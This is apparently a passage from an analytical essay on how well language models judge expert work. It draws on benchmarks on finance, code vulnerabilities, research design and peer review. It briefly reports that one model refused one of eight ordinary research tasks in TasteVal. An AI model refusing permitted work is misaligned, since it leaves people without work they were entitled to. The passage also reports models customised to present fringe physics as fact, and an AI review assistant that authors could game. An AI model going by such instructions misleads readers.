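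Goldman warns novices against simply siding with the majority of experts, since experts who copy one another may add no evidence. His underlying principle is roughly that an opinion adds weight only if it is independent. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the majority is often a bad idea but argues that this principle isn't true in general.

If one LLM judge on a panel is right 80% of the time and chooses between two equally likely answers, the odds are 4 to 1 that its choice is correct. Agreement from a second, independent judge raises the odds to 16 to 1, but agreement from a judge that always repeats the first leaves them at 4 to 1. If the second judge repeats every correct verdict but only half of the wrong ones, its agreement raises them to 8 to 1. Models trained on much the same text probably fall somewhere between copying and independence, so their agreement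 is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges.

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) assumed that a model that can't reliably answer a question can't reliably mark answers to it either. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept 350 on which it had produced both a right and a wrong answer. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style gave little indication of which was right. GPT-4o and many other strong models of the time did only slightly better than random guessing at picking the right answer.

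The scoring was strict, though, because each judge compared every pair in both orders and a changed verdict counted as an error. A judge that was independently right 71% of the time in each order would score only 50%. The result is also mainly of historical interest, because newer models can answer much harder questions. The benchmark includes only questions that GPT-4o answered inconsistently, so it can't measure how much better GPT-4o would have judged answers to questions it found easy.

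For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each question. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts for the first nine months. The company pays $3,000 at the start and makes two later payments of $9,000 each. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, so the expense for the nine months is $7,875, although the company has paid only $3,000 by then.

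Six models answered these questions and 40 more on mathematics and reasoning, producing 1,200 answers. Three people marked each answer and counted it as wrong if it contained any mistake. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of answers on which the markers reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then judged pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The table shows their agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa), separately for questions each judge had answered correctly and questions it had got wrong.

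| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Expert reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own answer as reference | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

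If there were no ties, GPT-4o's kappas of 0.78 and 0.30 would correspond to accuracies of about 89% and 65%. The questions it got wrong may have been harder to mark for other reasons, such as subtler mistakes in the answers. But its kappa on those questions rose to 0.83 when it was given an expert's reference answer, so it had mainly lacked the right answer.

The reference helped because it was correct, whoever wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' average kappa was 0.69 when given the experts' references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's own answers, which people had checked. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with an unrelated one and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Unchecked references are risky. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions from a widely used benchmark,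 and found that 15 were wrong or badly reasoned.

Part of the gap between the two groups of questions could come from models favouring their own answers. A judge that preferred its own answer would do well on questions it had answered correctly and badly on those it had answered wrongly. If Krumdick and colleagues drew the pairs evenly from the six models, each judge's own answer would be in about a third of them.

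The judges accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. But this bias is hard to separate from missing knowledge, because a model that has made a mistake is likely to accept the same mistake when grading. A simple check would be to leave out the pairs that contain the judge's own answers.

These judges are all old models, and current models could answer many more of the questions. The problem should still occur, but on harder questions.

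### Surface cues

A model can also know enough to judge the work and still respond to the wrong features. The cleanest test is to change how the work looks without changing its quality.

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could find security vulnerabilities in code. Changing the names of functions or variables caused leading models of the time, such as GPT-4 and PaLM2, to give wrong answers in 26% of cases, and adding library functions did so in 17%. The models also tended to focus on names that sounded related to security, and they often called repaired code vulnerable.

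*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models that correctly judge code to be vulnerable also identify the right flaw. Ten models were given 114 pieces of code with known vulnerabilities and the repaired version of each, one piece at a time. GPT-5 then compared each model's explanations with the known causes. A manual check of 400 of these comparisons found that GPT-5 was wrong in 9% of its rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances.

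Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) had a wrong explanation. In one example, a function could read past the end of a piece of memory because of how it used *strncpy*, a command for copying text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labeled the function vulnerable but attributed the flaw to *sprintf*, a different command with a bad reputation among C programmers. It described the use of *strncpy* as good practice, so a developer who followed this advice would fix the wrong line.

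But the 30.3% is partly what guessing would produce. Only 52.5% of the models' 4,560 verdicts were correct. Half of the code was vulnerable, and a coin toss would be right half the time without any valid explanation. The finding shows that a correct verdict is weak evidence of understanding, but not what the models were responding to.

A second experiment by Lu and colleagues is better evidence on that point. They took 100 short programs from a public test collection and changed them in ways that don't affect what they do, such as renaming variables and adding code that never runs. They checked that every program still compiled and had the same flaw. The table shows each model's F1 score, counting a vulnerable program as found only if the model's explanation is right. In the last two columns, the prompt named the type of flaw to look for.

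| Model | Original | Changed | Original, type named | Changed, type named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
| Grok-4 | 69.2 | 23.6 | 92.8 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.5 | 11.9 | 67.3 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| Average of ten models | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |

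With the basic prompt, the changes halved the average score. The models must have relied on something other than what the programs do, but this may not have been a surface cue in the usual sense. The test collection is public, so the models may have memorised parts of it. The original collection also contains comments and names that reveal the flaws. Lu and colleagues removed these before making the other changes, but their description doesn't make clear whether the "original" programs in the comparison still had them. Good names also help people understand code, and the study has no human baseline.

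Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro the type of flaw raised its score on the changed programs from 22.9 to 80.0. So it could usually explain the flaw once it knew what to look for, and much of the drop in its score came from failing to find the flaw without that hint.

Lu and colleagues also sorted the wrong explanations from their first experiment into 12 types. One type is treating a superficial feature of the code as the cause of the flaw, but the types they highlight as especially frequent are ignoring contrary evidence, such as a safety check already in the code, and misunderstanding the logic within a function. Poor comprehension of the code is therefore at least as important a problem as reliance on surface cues.

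### Tacit knowledge

Knowing the facts and understanding the text well are not enough if the standard for expert work is unwritten. The sociologist Harry Collins has studied this problem for decades among physicists who try to detect gravitational waves. He can't do the calculations or build the equipment, but he learned to discuss the field by talking with the physicists for years. He calls this ability *interactional expertise*.

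To test it, Collins used an *imitation game*, in which a judge questions two hidden people and tries to tell the expert from the imitator. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) describes early versions that Collins and Robert Evans ran with colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. For the physics version, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them. Nine other physicists then read both sets of answers. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins 2016) reports that seven of the nine couldn't tell who was who and two thought Collins was the physicist.

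In 2015 Collins repeated the game with eight new questions and more kinds of people. The markers scored each answer from 1 (doesn't know the physics) to 4 (knows it), so the maximum total was 32. The "informed" social scientists knew Collins's work on the field.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 informed social scientists | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
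|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 informed social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists scored their colleagues ten points higher than the informed social scientists, while the uninformed social scientists scored the two groups equally. General scientific training didn't reliably help. Two physicists from other specialities marked the answers later, and one scored the specialists clearly higher while the other gave everyone between 17 and 19. With so few markers, the exact gaps don't mean much, but the pattern is what one would expect if recognising expertise takes expertise in the same field.

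Collins's marks, the most relevant to LLM judges, separated the specialists from the informed social scientists by 12 points, more than the specialists' own marks did. So a fluent outsider with enough of the right exposure can mark work well without being able to do it.

That exposure has to stay current. Collins marked the physicists down on one question because he thought a certain kind of interference came mainly from changes in air density. That had been the accepted view a decade earlier, but specialists now put more weight on small ripples in the ground. A language model with outdated training data could make the same mistake.

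Part of what specialists know is whom to take seriously. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave research whose reputation had collapsed, published a paper claiming new evidence of the waves. When the sociologist Harry Collins asked physicists about it, he found that none of them had read it. The paper looks respectable, and in 2015 it passed the automatic screening of the preprint server arXiv.

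In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that language models lack this kind of knowledge. Their main example is an earlier study in which Collins sent physicists a paper where a physics professor attacked the standard design of gravitational-wave detectors. One physicist called it "professionally done", but they all recognised it as fringe work and chose not to pursue it.

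Most of their reasons had little to do with the paper's argument. They hadn't heard of the author or the journal, and hadn't seen the paper or anything similar by him before. The author had achieved little in science. The journal and the paper drew on the same small circle of authors and citations. The style was subtly wrong, and the paper resembled other cranky attacks on relativity. Collins added an eighth reason, that physicists' training directs their attention to some work and away from the rest.

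Collins and Thorne say that physicists learn these criteria almost entirely through social contact, much of it conversation within small groups that language models can't join. This is plausible for style, but less convincing for the author's record or the journal's citations, which a model with a search tool could look up. Several of the criteria are also surface cues, and the physicists had learned from experience which ones to use. This suggests that tacit knowledge and surface cues overlap, since part of an expert's tacit knowledge is a good set of cues.

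The study tested 18 models and model versions on whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them correctly rejected the link. But scientists have written a great deal about that question, so it doesn't test knowledge that exists mainly in conversation. No language model was given the fringe paper to assess.

In a follow-up study, *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave each of two customised versions of ChatGPT ten fringe physics papers from viXra, a server that hosts work outside the scientific mainstream. One set was about gravitational waves and the other about the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. The researchers instructed both models to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream physics.

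Two experts marked the answers out of ten. When asked whether the fine-structure constant can be expressed using a number from the physics of crystals, ordinary ChatGPT answered that there was no known relationship and got 7 and 8. The customised version answered yes and got zero from both experts. The gap was similar on the other questions.

This shows how easily someone can make a model present fringe science as fact, but it doesn't test the model's judgment. The customised models followed their instructions, and ordinary ChatGPT gave mostly mainstream answers. A proper test would mix fringe and mainstream papers, remove the authors' names from half of them, and ask an unmodified model which ones specialists would ignore.

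In an informal test, Collins and colleagues asked several models to write up the discovery of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses orbiting a neutron star of 10 solar masses. No neutron star can be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models pointed this out. None pointed out that current detectors couldn't have picked up such a system. However, the models were asked to write a paper, and they might catch more errors if asked to review one.

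The strongest reply to the argument from tacit knowledge is that experts leave records of their decisions even when they don't write down their reasons. Journals accept or reject papers, and physicists choose which work to cite. A model could learn the standard from enough of these decisions, as the models fine-tuned on journal tiers may have done. Collins and Thorne concede that models might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" through written sources. But they object that statistical measures of what a field takes seriously would rule out new ideas, which have no written support at first.

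The history of one type of laser shows that expert knowledge can be missing from text and later be written down. Early builders often failed because they put a heavy component on the bench, which made one of its wires too long. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its layout, with the component upside down above the laser, and their lasers could work. The field did not widely understand and write down why the short wire mattered until later. A language model trained after that could learn the rule from text, but an earlier one would have had little to learn it from.

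Records also don't show why experts made a decision. A paper that nobody cites may be bad or just new. As with the journal tiers, a model can predict decisions by learning which topics a field favours. The reply is therefore strongest for settled standards with many recorded decisions, and weakest for new work.

### Scores that leave out what the model has encoded

A model that scores poorly may still have detected quality. Haldar and colleagues examined the internals of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, the two models whose fluency scores for SummEval's news summaries disagreed badly with the experts'.

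As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Haldar and colleagues recorded these numbers just before the model gave its score, then used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to convert them into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each criterion, they found between 42 and 87 features that were more active on either the summaries experts had rated highly or those they had rated poorly. They then used 1,280 summaries to train a *probe*, a simple program that predicts the experts' rating from these features, and tested it on another 320. The table shows agreement with the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

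| Criterion | Gemma 3: reported score | Probe | Qwen 3.5: reported score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probe did better than the reported score in seven of eight cases, although the differences for relevance could be due to chance. But the comparison favours the probe because it learned from the experts' ratings, while the models received only a rubric. The probe could have gained an advantage just by learning how generous the experts were.

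Haldar and colleagues checked this by training another simple program to predict the experts' ratings from only the probabilities that the model assigned to the five possible scores. For fluency, this raised alpha to 0.38 for Gemma 3 and 0.39 for Qwen 3.5, closing 82% and 71%, respectively, of the gap between the reported score and the probe. Most of the apparent hidden knowledge about fluency was therefore already in the models' output, but on the wrong scale.

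Gemma 3's fluency ratings were very inaccurate. The experts' median rating was 5 for 86% of the summaries, but Gemma 3 gave the same rating as the experts to only 13% of the summaries. Its ranking of the summaries still agreed weakly with theirs.

The rest of the gap suggests that the models encoded something about fluency that their output didn't express. But the same 16 summarising programs produced the training and test summaries, so the probe could instead have learned to recognise the better programs. This is less likely, though still possible, because simple properties of the text, such as length and punctuation, predicted the experts' ratings very poorly. It also isn't clear what Gemma 3's features represent, since their published descriptions mostly concern things like numbers and code, and nobody has shown that changing the features would change the score.

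The study also covers only two models, and only short news summaries, which take much less expertise to judge than a legal brief or a research plan. A probe can only recover what a model has encoded, so if the model has never learned why encrypting passwords instead of hashing them is a mistake, the probe may find nothing about it.

### Which explanation fits which failure

The four explanations fit different failures, and some fit better than others.

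| Failure | Likeliest explanation | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing wrong answers to finance questions | Missing knowledge | Judges may favour their own answers |
| Losing track of a flaw after harmless changes to code | Surface cues | Memorised programs, and changes that may make code harder to read |
| Scoring template-like physics plans too highly | Surface cues | Nobody knows which plans would work |
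| Misreading criteria for a penetration test | Tacit knowledge | Clearer wording fixed the known cases |
| Ranking AI safety proposals near chance | Tacit knowledge, or giving novelty too little weight | Few pairs, and experts who often disagree |
| Rating fluent summaries as poor | Poor reporting | A rubric that penalised lower-case text |
| Putting management pitches in the wrong tier | Poor reporting | Fine-tuning also improved the ranking |

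The AI safety proposals are the hardest case. Stronger models weren't reliably better, so missing knowledge is unlikely to be the main problem. If the problem was tacit knowledge, giving the models examples of the researchers' earlier ratings should have helped, but this had mixed results. The models' neglect of novelty looks more like poor reporting, but they gave their novelty ratings openly when asked.

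### An experiment to separate them

No study described here tests all four explanations on the same work. An experiment could do so with pairs of answers to questions like the password one, if specialists agreed on which answer in each pair was better. The judge would first answer every question, then compare each pair without help, and then compare it again after each of the changes below.

| Change | Control | Explanation it tests |
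|---|---|---|
| Add a correct reference answer | An unrelated reference answer | Missing knowledge |
| Rewrite both answers in the same style and at the same length | A rewrite that keeps the original differences | Surface cues |
| Add experts' past choices in the same field, without reasons | Past choices from another field | Tacit knowledge |
| Predict the experts' choice from the model's internal features | A prediction from its output probabilities | Poor reporting |

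If a reference answer helps a judge only on questions the judge itself got wrong, the problem is probably missing knowledge, but if it also helps on questions the judge got right, the judge had knowledge it didn't fully use. GPT-4o's results in the finance study suggest some of both, since an expert reference helped it even on questions it had answered correctly.

The experts' past choices could also teach the judge which surface cues they like, so the experiment should test whether those choices help the judge on the rewritten answers as well as the originals. If the benefit disappears once style and length are equal, the judge has learned the experts' taste in presentation rather than their standard of quality.

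Such an experiment would need more pairs than most of the studies of expert preference have used. It would need about 150 pairs per condition, with different pairs in each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 75%. Using the same pairs in every condition would probably reduce that number, but 20 or 30 pairs would still be far too few.

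## Whether a poor judge can still do expert work

A model might do expert work well even if it judges such work badly. In people, at least, one of these abilities can exist without the other. Harry Collins had the opposite profile, since he marked answers about gravitational waves well without being able to do the physics.

### Why expert work seems to need judgement

Experts constantly compare their own options. A programmer chooses between two designs, and a scientist chooses which experiment to run next. A model that can't tell better options from worse ones gains little from thinking of several.

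Suppose a model writes two drafts, each independently acceptable with probability *p*. When only one is acceptable, the model picks it with probability *a*. Its final choice is then acceptable with probability

p² + 2p(1 − p)a

If *p* is 0.5 and the model chooses at random, the result is 50%, the same as writing one draft. If *a* is 0.9, the result is 70%. Poor judgement therefore removes the benefit of a second draft, but it doesn't make the final choice worse than the model's typical draft unless the model tends to prefer the bad one. If its typical draft is already at expert level, its final choice is too.

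Poor judgment does more harm in long plans. If a project involves ten choices between a workable option and an unworkable one, someone who is right 90% of the time gets all ten right in 35% of projects, while someone who is right 60% of the time does so in 0.6%.

Models may also favor their own work over better work from others. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had models compare their own answers with other models' answers. When Qwen2.5-72B's answer to a mathematics problem was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Reasoning at length before choosing reduced this bias.

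### What feedback can replace

The calculation about long plans assumes that mistakes stay hidden. If a bad choice fails immediately and the other option is still available, the ten choices take an average of 11 attempts for the better judge and 14 for the worse one. With this feedback, the worse judge needs about a quarter more attempts, whereas without it the project is almost certain to fail.

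Programmers get this kind of feedback from tests, and mathematicians can get it from software that checks proofs, but someone reading a finished proposal has no similar check to run.

How much feedback helps depends on how easy the work is to check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) contrasts Sudoku, where checking a completed grid is much easier than filling it in, with multiplying matrices, where checking the answer takes much the same knowledge as finding it.

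*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that three models were more accurate at checking the steps in their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems than at writing them. This is weak evidence that checking was easier, because a checker can match the writer's accuracy by accepting every step, and can exceed it by rejecting every step on a problem where most are wrong.

### Designing experiments with results to learn from

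Jaffe and Sherburn built *TasteVal* to measure how well models design experiments and learn from the results. It has eight open-ended AI research tasks in areas such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The tested model describes each experiment in words. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, so differences in the tested models' programming skill should matter little. Each attempt can use one high-end processor for 40 hours.

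Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had the same limits and coding agent but no other AI help. They paid the experts to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

The *compute multiplier* is the processor time the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the processor time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) on seven tasks, and it refused the eighth. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, including their pay.

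Models that judge proposals poorly can still do expert work well. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% at judging the proposals that Baig and colleagues used, but it had a multiplier of 1.12 on four of the tasks. The interval runs from 0.64 to 1.85, so the model may have been somewhat better or worse than the best expert, but it was clearly better than a novice.

One explanation is that a model can have good ideas without being able to rank them. If 20% of a model's ideas work and 10% of an expert's do, the model needs five experiments on average to find a working idea, and the expert needs ten. The model's multiplier would be 2 even if it tried its ideas in random order.

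The models did have some foresight, though. Jaffe and Sherburn had them predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same run. Their predictions closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. The TASTE proposals came with no earlier results, and the correct answers were experts' preferences rather than experimental outcomes.

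Feedback also seems to matter. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the running scores. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts never attempted this harder version. Without the scores, both models had to judge how best to measure their progress, and they built their own tests. Opus 5 often used public data that it thought would resemble the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

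The models still had weaknesses in judgement. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

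The tasks also suit a researcher who relies on feedback, because scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and someone else has already chosen the problem. *TasteVal* is good evidence that a poor judge of proposals can run a productive series of experiments, but not that it can decide what is worth studying.

### Writing programs and finding their faults

Programming allows a closer comparison, because a model can both solve a problem and look for faults in another solution to it. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 76 competition problems and 173 faulty model-written solutions to those problems. Each faulty solution passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests, so the faults were fairly subtle.

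To expose a fault, a model had to supply a valid input on which the program fails and the correct output for that input. The table shows percentages for seven of the models. In the last column, the models weren't told that the program was faulty.

| Model | Problems solved | Faulty programs flagged | Faults exposed when told of them | Faults flagged and exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1 | 80.4 | 68.8 | 48.0 |
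| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.6 | 83.2 | 69.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 82.7 | 79.8 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.1 | 83.8 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9 | 78.6 | 70.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 48.7 | 54.9 | 52.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 39.9 | 26.0 | 15.6 |
| Average of all 12 | 63.1 | 71.4 | 61.3 | 49.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most problems but flagged and exposed fewer than half of the faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved far fewer problems but exposed many more faults. So a model can be much more reliable at writing correct programs than at showing what is wrong with incorrect ones.

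Reasoning about faults seems to scale with coding ability in Bansal and colleagues' results, although they conclude that it doesn't. Across the 12 models, the correlation between problems solved and faulty programs flagged is 0.88, or 0.80 without Flash-Lite, which did badly at everything. The correlation between problems solved and faults exposed when the model is told of them is 0.80, or 0.64 without Flash-Lite. Still, someone who knew only how many faulty programs a model flagged could predict its share of solved problems only to within about 20 percentage points either way.

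The flagging scores also appear to leave out correct programs, since each score matches a whole number of programs out of 173, the number that were faulty. If they do, a model could score 100% by calling every program faulty. Exposing a fault is a better test because the model has to show that the fault exists.

Poor diagnosis can make a model's own work worse. When told that a program was faulty, the models repaired it 47.6% of the time, but only 41.6% of the time when they first wrote a test to guide the repair. The rate fell because a test that misses the fault can lead the model to change the wrong thing. On programs where the tests were valid, repairs succeeded about as often as without a test.

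However, *VIBEPASS* measures reasoning, whereas a working programmer can also run code. A model that can solve the problem could write its own solution, run it and the program being judged on thousands of inputs, and look for differences in the output. Skill at writing programs would then partly make up for weakness at spotting faults.

### Whether better producers are better judges

Several studies have measured how well the same models do work and judge it, and their results seem to conflict. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models by the quality of their replies to users' requests and by their accuracy in judging such replies. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.84 on one set of requests and 0.97 on a more technical set. But both rankings used GPT-4o's judgments as the standard, so a model with similar preferences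 would do well in both. Liu and colleagues also excluded the comparisons on which GPT-4o gave inconsistent verdicts, more than half of the total, and the correlation was lower when these were included.

Chen and colleagues avoided that problem by using questions with known answers. Across 11 models, the correlation between accuracy at answering and accuracy at judging was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for factual knowledge and 0.90 for code. But each judge compared its own answer with another model's, and only pairs with exactly one right answer counted. If a judge answers 80% of questions correctly and its rival independently answers 50% correctly, the judge would be right in 80% of those pairs by always picking its own answer. A judge that answers only 50% correctly would be right in 50%. Models that answer more accurately would therefore look like better judges even if every model always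 picked its own answer.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had 11 models mark answers by three other models, which avoids this problem too. Models that answered more questions correctly were generally better markers. Lin and colleagues then asked whether each model marked more accurately on the particular questions it could answer. They had to allow for the models' tendency to accept answers, which makes marking look more accurate when the answer is right. If *G* records whether the judge answered the question correctly, *J* whether it marked correctly and *A* whether the marked answer was right, the correlation between *G* and *J* after allowing for *A* is

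r<sub>GJ·A</sub> = (r<sub>GJ</sub> − r<sub>GA</sub>r<sub>JA</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>GA</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>JA</sub>²))

The correlation between answering a question correctly and marking answers to it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 cases reported, and it never reached 0.5. Lin and colleagues' conclusion that judging is largely independent of answering is too strong. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and its marking is 85% accurate on those questions and 60% accurate on the rest. The correlation is only about 0.27, but the 25-point difference in accuracy matters a great deal to anyone relying on the marks.

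The link gets stronger when judges use their own answers as references, which raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average in Lin and colleagues' study. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that models often solve the problem themselves and compare answers without being told to, so on hard problems they reject correct answers that differ from their own wrong ones. A judge can therefore fail to recognise a right answer because it couldn't produce one itself, as with the finance questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer.

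Together, these results suggest that a model that judges much worse than another probably also produces weaker work. Its judging score doesn't show whether that work reaches an expert standard.

### Checking a design and diagnosing one

Judging also includes several skills, and a model can have one without another. In *Efficient Interns or Senior Engineers*, Saad, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied two aspects of good software design. *Cohesion* is how closely the parts of a class (a unit of code) belong together, and *coupling* is how strongly classes depend on one another. The researchers created bad designs, for example by moving code from unrelated classes into a tidy one.

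The easiest task was checking a claim, such as "these two classes are tightly coupled." In the guided task, the model or person got one item and had to find everything related to it. The open-ended task gave no hints. Five models and seven people with experience in software development or research did all three tasks. The table shows results on the designs with the most irrelevant code, except for guided cohesion, where only results for less cluttered designs are available. Scores are F1, except for open-ended cohesion, where 0 means grouping the code no better than chance and 1 means grouping it perfectly.

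| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Coupling: check a claim | 0.997 | 0.989 |
| Coupling: guided | 0.823 | 0.733 |
| Coupling: open-ended | 0.483 | 0.377 |
| Cohesion: check a claim | 0.949 | 0.801 |
| Cohesion: guided | 0.870 | 0.759 |
| Cohesion: open-ended | 0.704 | 0.419 |

The models matched people at checking claims about coupling, but not claims about cohesion. They fell furthest behind on open-ended tasks about cohesion. Each result comes from at most seven tasks. The models were also small or old, so current models may do much better.

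A larger comparison, with no human participants, shows that skill at checking claims can be a poor predictor of skill at open-ended diagnosis. On coupling problems with little irrelevant code, GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.965 at checking claims, compared with 0.788 for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On the open-ended task, GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.319, while the DeepSeek model averaged 0.589.

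Part of the difficulty was that models didn't examine all the code, so they could miss tight coupling even if they knew what it was. On the most cluttered coupling problems, the largest DeepSeek model mentioned only about 61% of the classes in its reasoning.

### What a failed test counts against

How much a failed discrimination test says about a model's competence depends mostly on what would correct its bad choices.

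| Work | What corrects a bad choice | Weight of a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code with thorough tests | Running the tests | Low |
| Improving a system with a quick, reliable score | The next score | Low |
| Designing software that is easy to maintain | Trouble with later changes | High |
| Choosing a research question | Results months or years later, if ever | High, if the experts' choices are a sound standard |
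| Reviewing other people's work | Often nothing | Very high, because judging is the work |

How much poor judgment affects a model's own work also depends on why it judges poorly. A model that prefers long answers may write good drafts but pick the wrong one. A model that scores work too harshly but ranks it correctly may have no trouble choosing between drafts.

Missing knowledge is more serious, because it affects the drafts themselves. If a model rates the beginner's password advice higher because it has learned that passwords should be encrypted, it will probably build a website that encrypts them instead of hashing them. Testing may not reveal the mistake, since users can log in just as easily either way.

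## Using model judgement in place of expert review

The software company Elastic runs a *bug bounty* programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws in its products. *Agents vs. agents*, a company post from August 2026, explains why Elastic built an AI agent to help *triage* the reports, which means deciding which are real and urgent. The programme received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, because language models had made reports so easy to write. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to assess a typical report, while the agent costs about $2 per report.

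### The case for replacing reviewers

Models are also much faster than people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviewed 22,977 papers for the AI conference AAAI-26 in less than a day, for under $1 each.

Relying only on human reviewers can do harm. Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, describes how Apple limited the number of reports each researcher can have open, to protect its engineers from many convincing but worthless ones. The limit blocked a startup from reporting a flaw that the startup says could give an attacker full control of a Mac.

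Human reviewers are also far from perfect. Experts judging research ideas often agreed with one another little more than by chance. On one exam, some models passed the test for replacing a human marker. Mistakes alone aren't a good reason to reject a model that marks as well as the person it replaces.

Banning models may not stop reviewers from using them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) cites a survey in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI during peer review. An official AI review is at least labelled, so authors and editors know a model wrote it.

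Another argument for using a model is that it can apply the same standard to every submission. But a model that underrates a certain kind of work can affect every paper of that kind, while a harsh human reviewer affects only a few papers. Authors can also revise a paper until the model rates it favorably. In 2024, the NeurIPS conference tried an AI assistant that checked papers against its submission checklist. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes the assistant as helpful but possible to game.

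### What a judge of a given accuracy can replace

Whether a judge is accurate enough depends on what happens after its verdict. Suppose 50 of 1,000 bug reports describe real flaws, and a judge correctly classifies 90% of the real reports and 90% of the others. It accepts 45 real reports and 95 worthless ones, and rejects 860, five of them real.

The judge is useful for choosing which reports engineers read. If they read only the 140 accepted reports, they save 86% of the work and miss five flaws, which may be acceptable if the flaws are minor or if the people who reported them can appeal. But the judge is far too inaccurate to decide which reports the company pays for. If the company pays for every accepted report without checking, about two-thirds of its payments go to worthless ones.

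Elastic's agent agreed with the company's engineers on 85% of 764 past reports. Elastic doesn't give the share of those reports that were valid, but an earlier test on 300 reports allows a rough estimate. In that test, the agent agreed with the engineers on 84% of reports, and 68% of those it accepted were valid. The agent now rejects about 70% of reports. If it rejected the same share in the test, it would have accepted 61 valid reports and 29 invalid ones, and wrongly rejected 19 valid ones. That would make 80 of the 300 reports valid, or about 27%.

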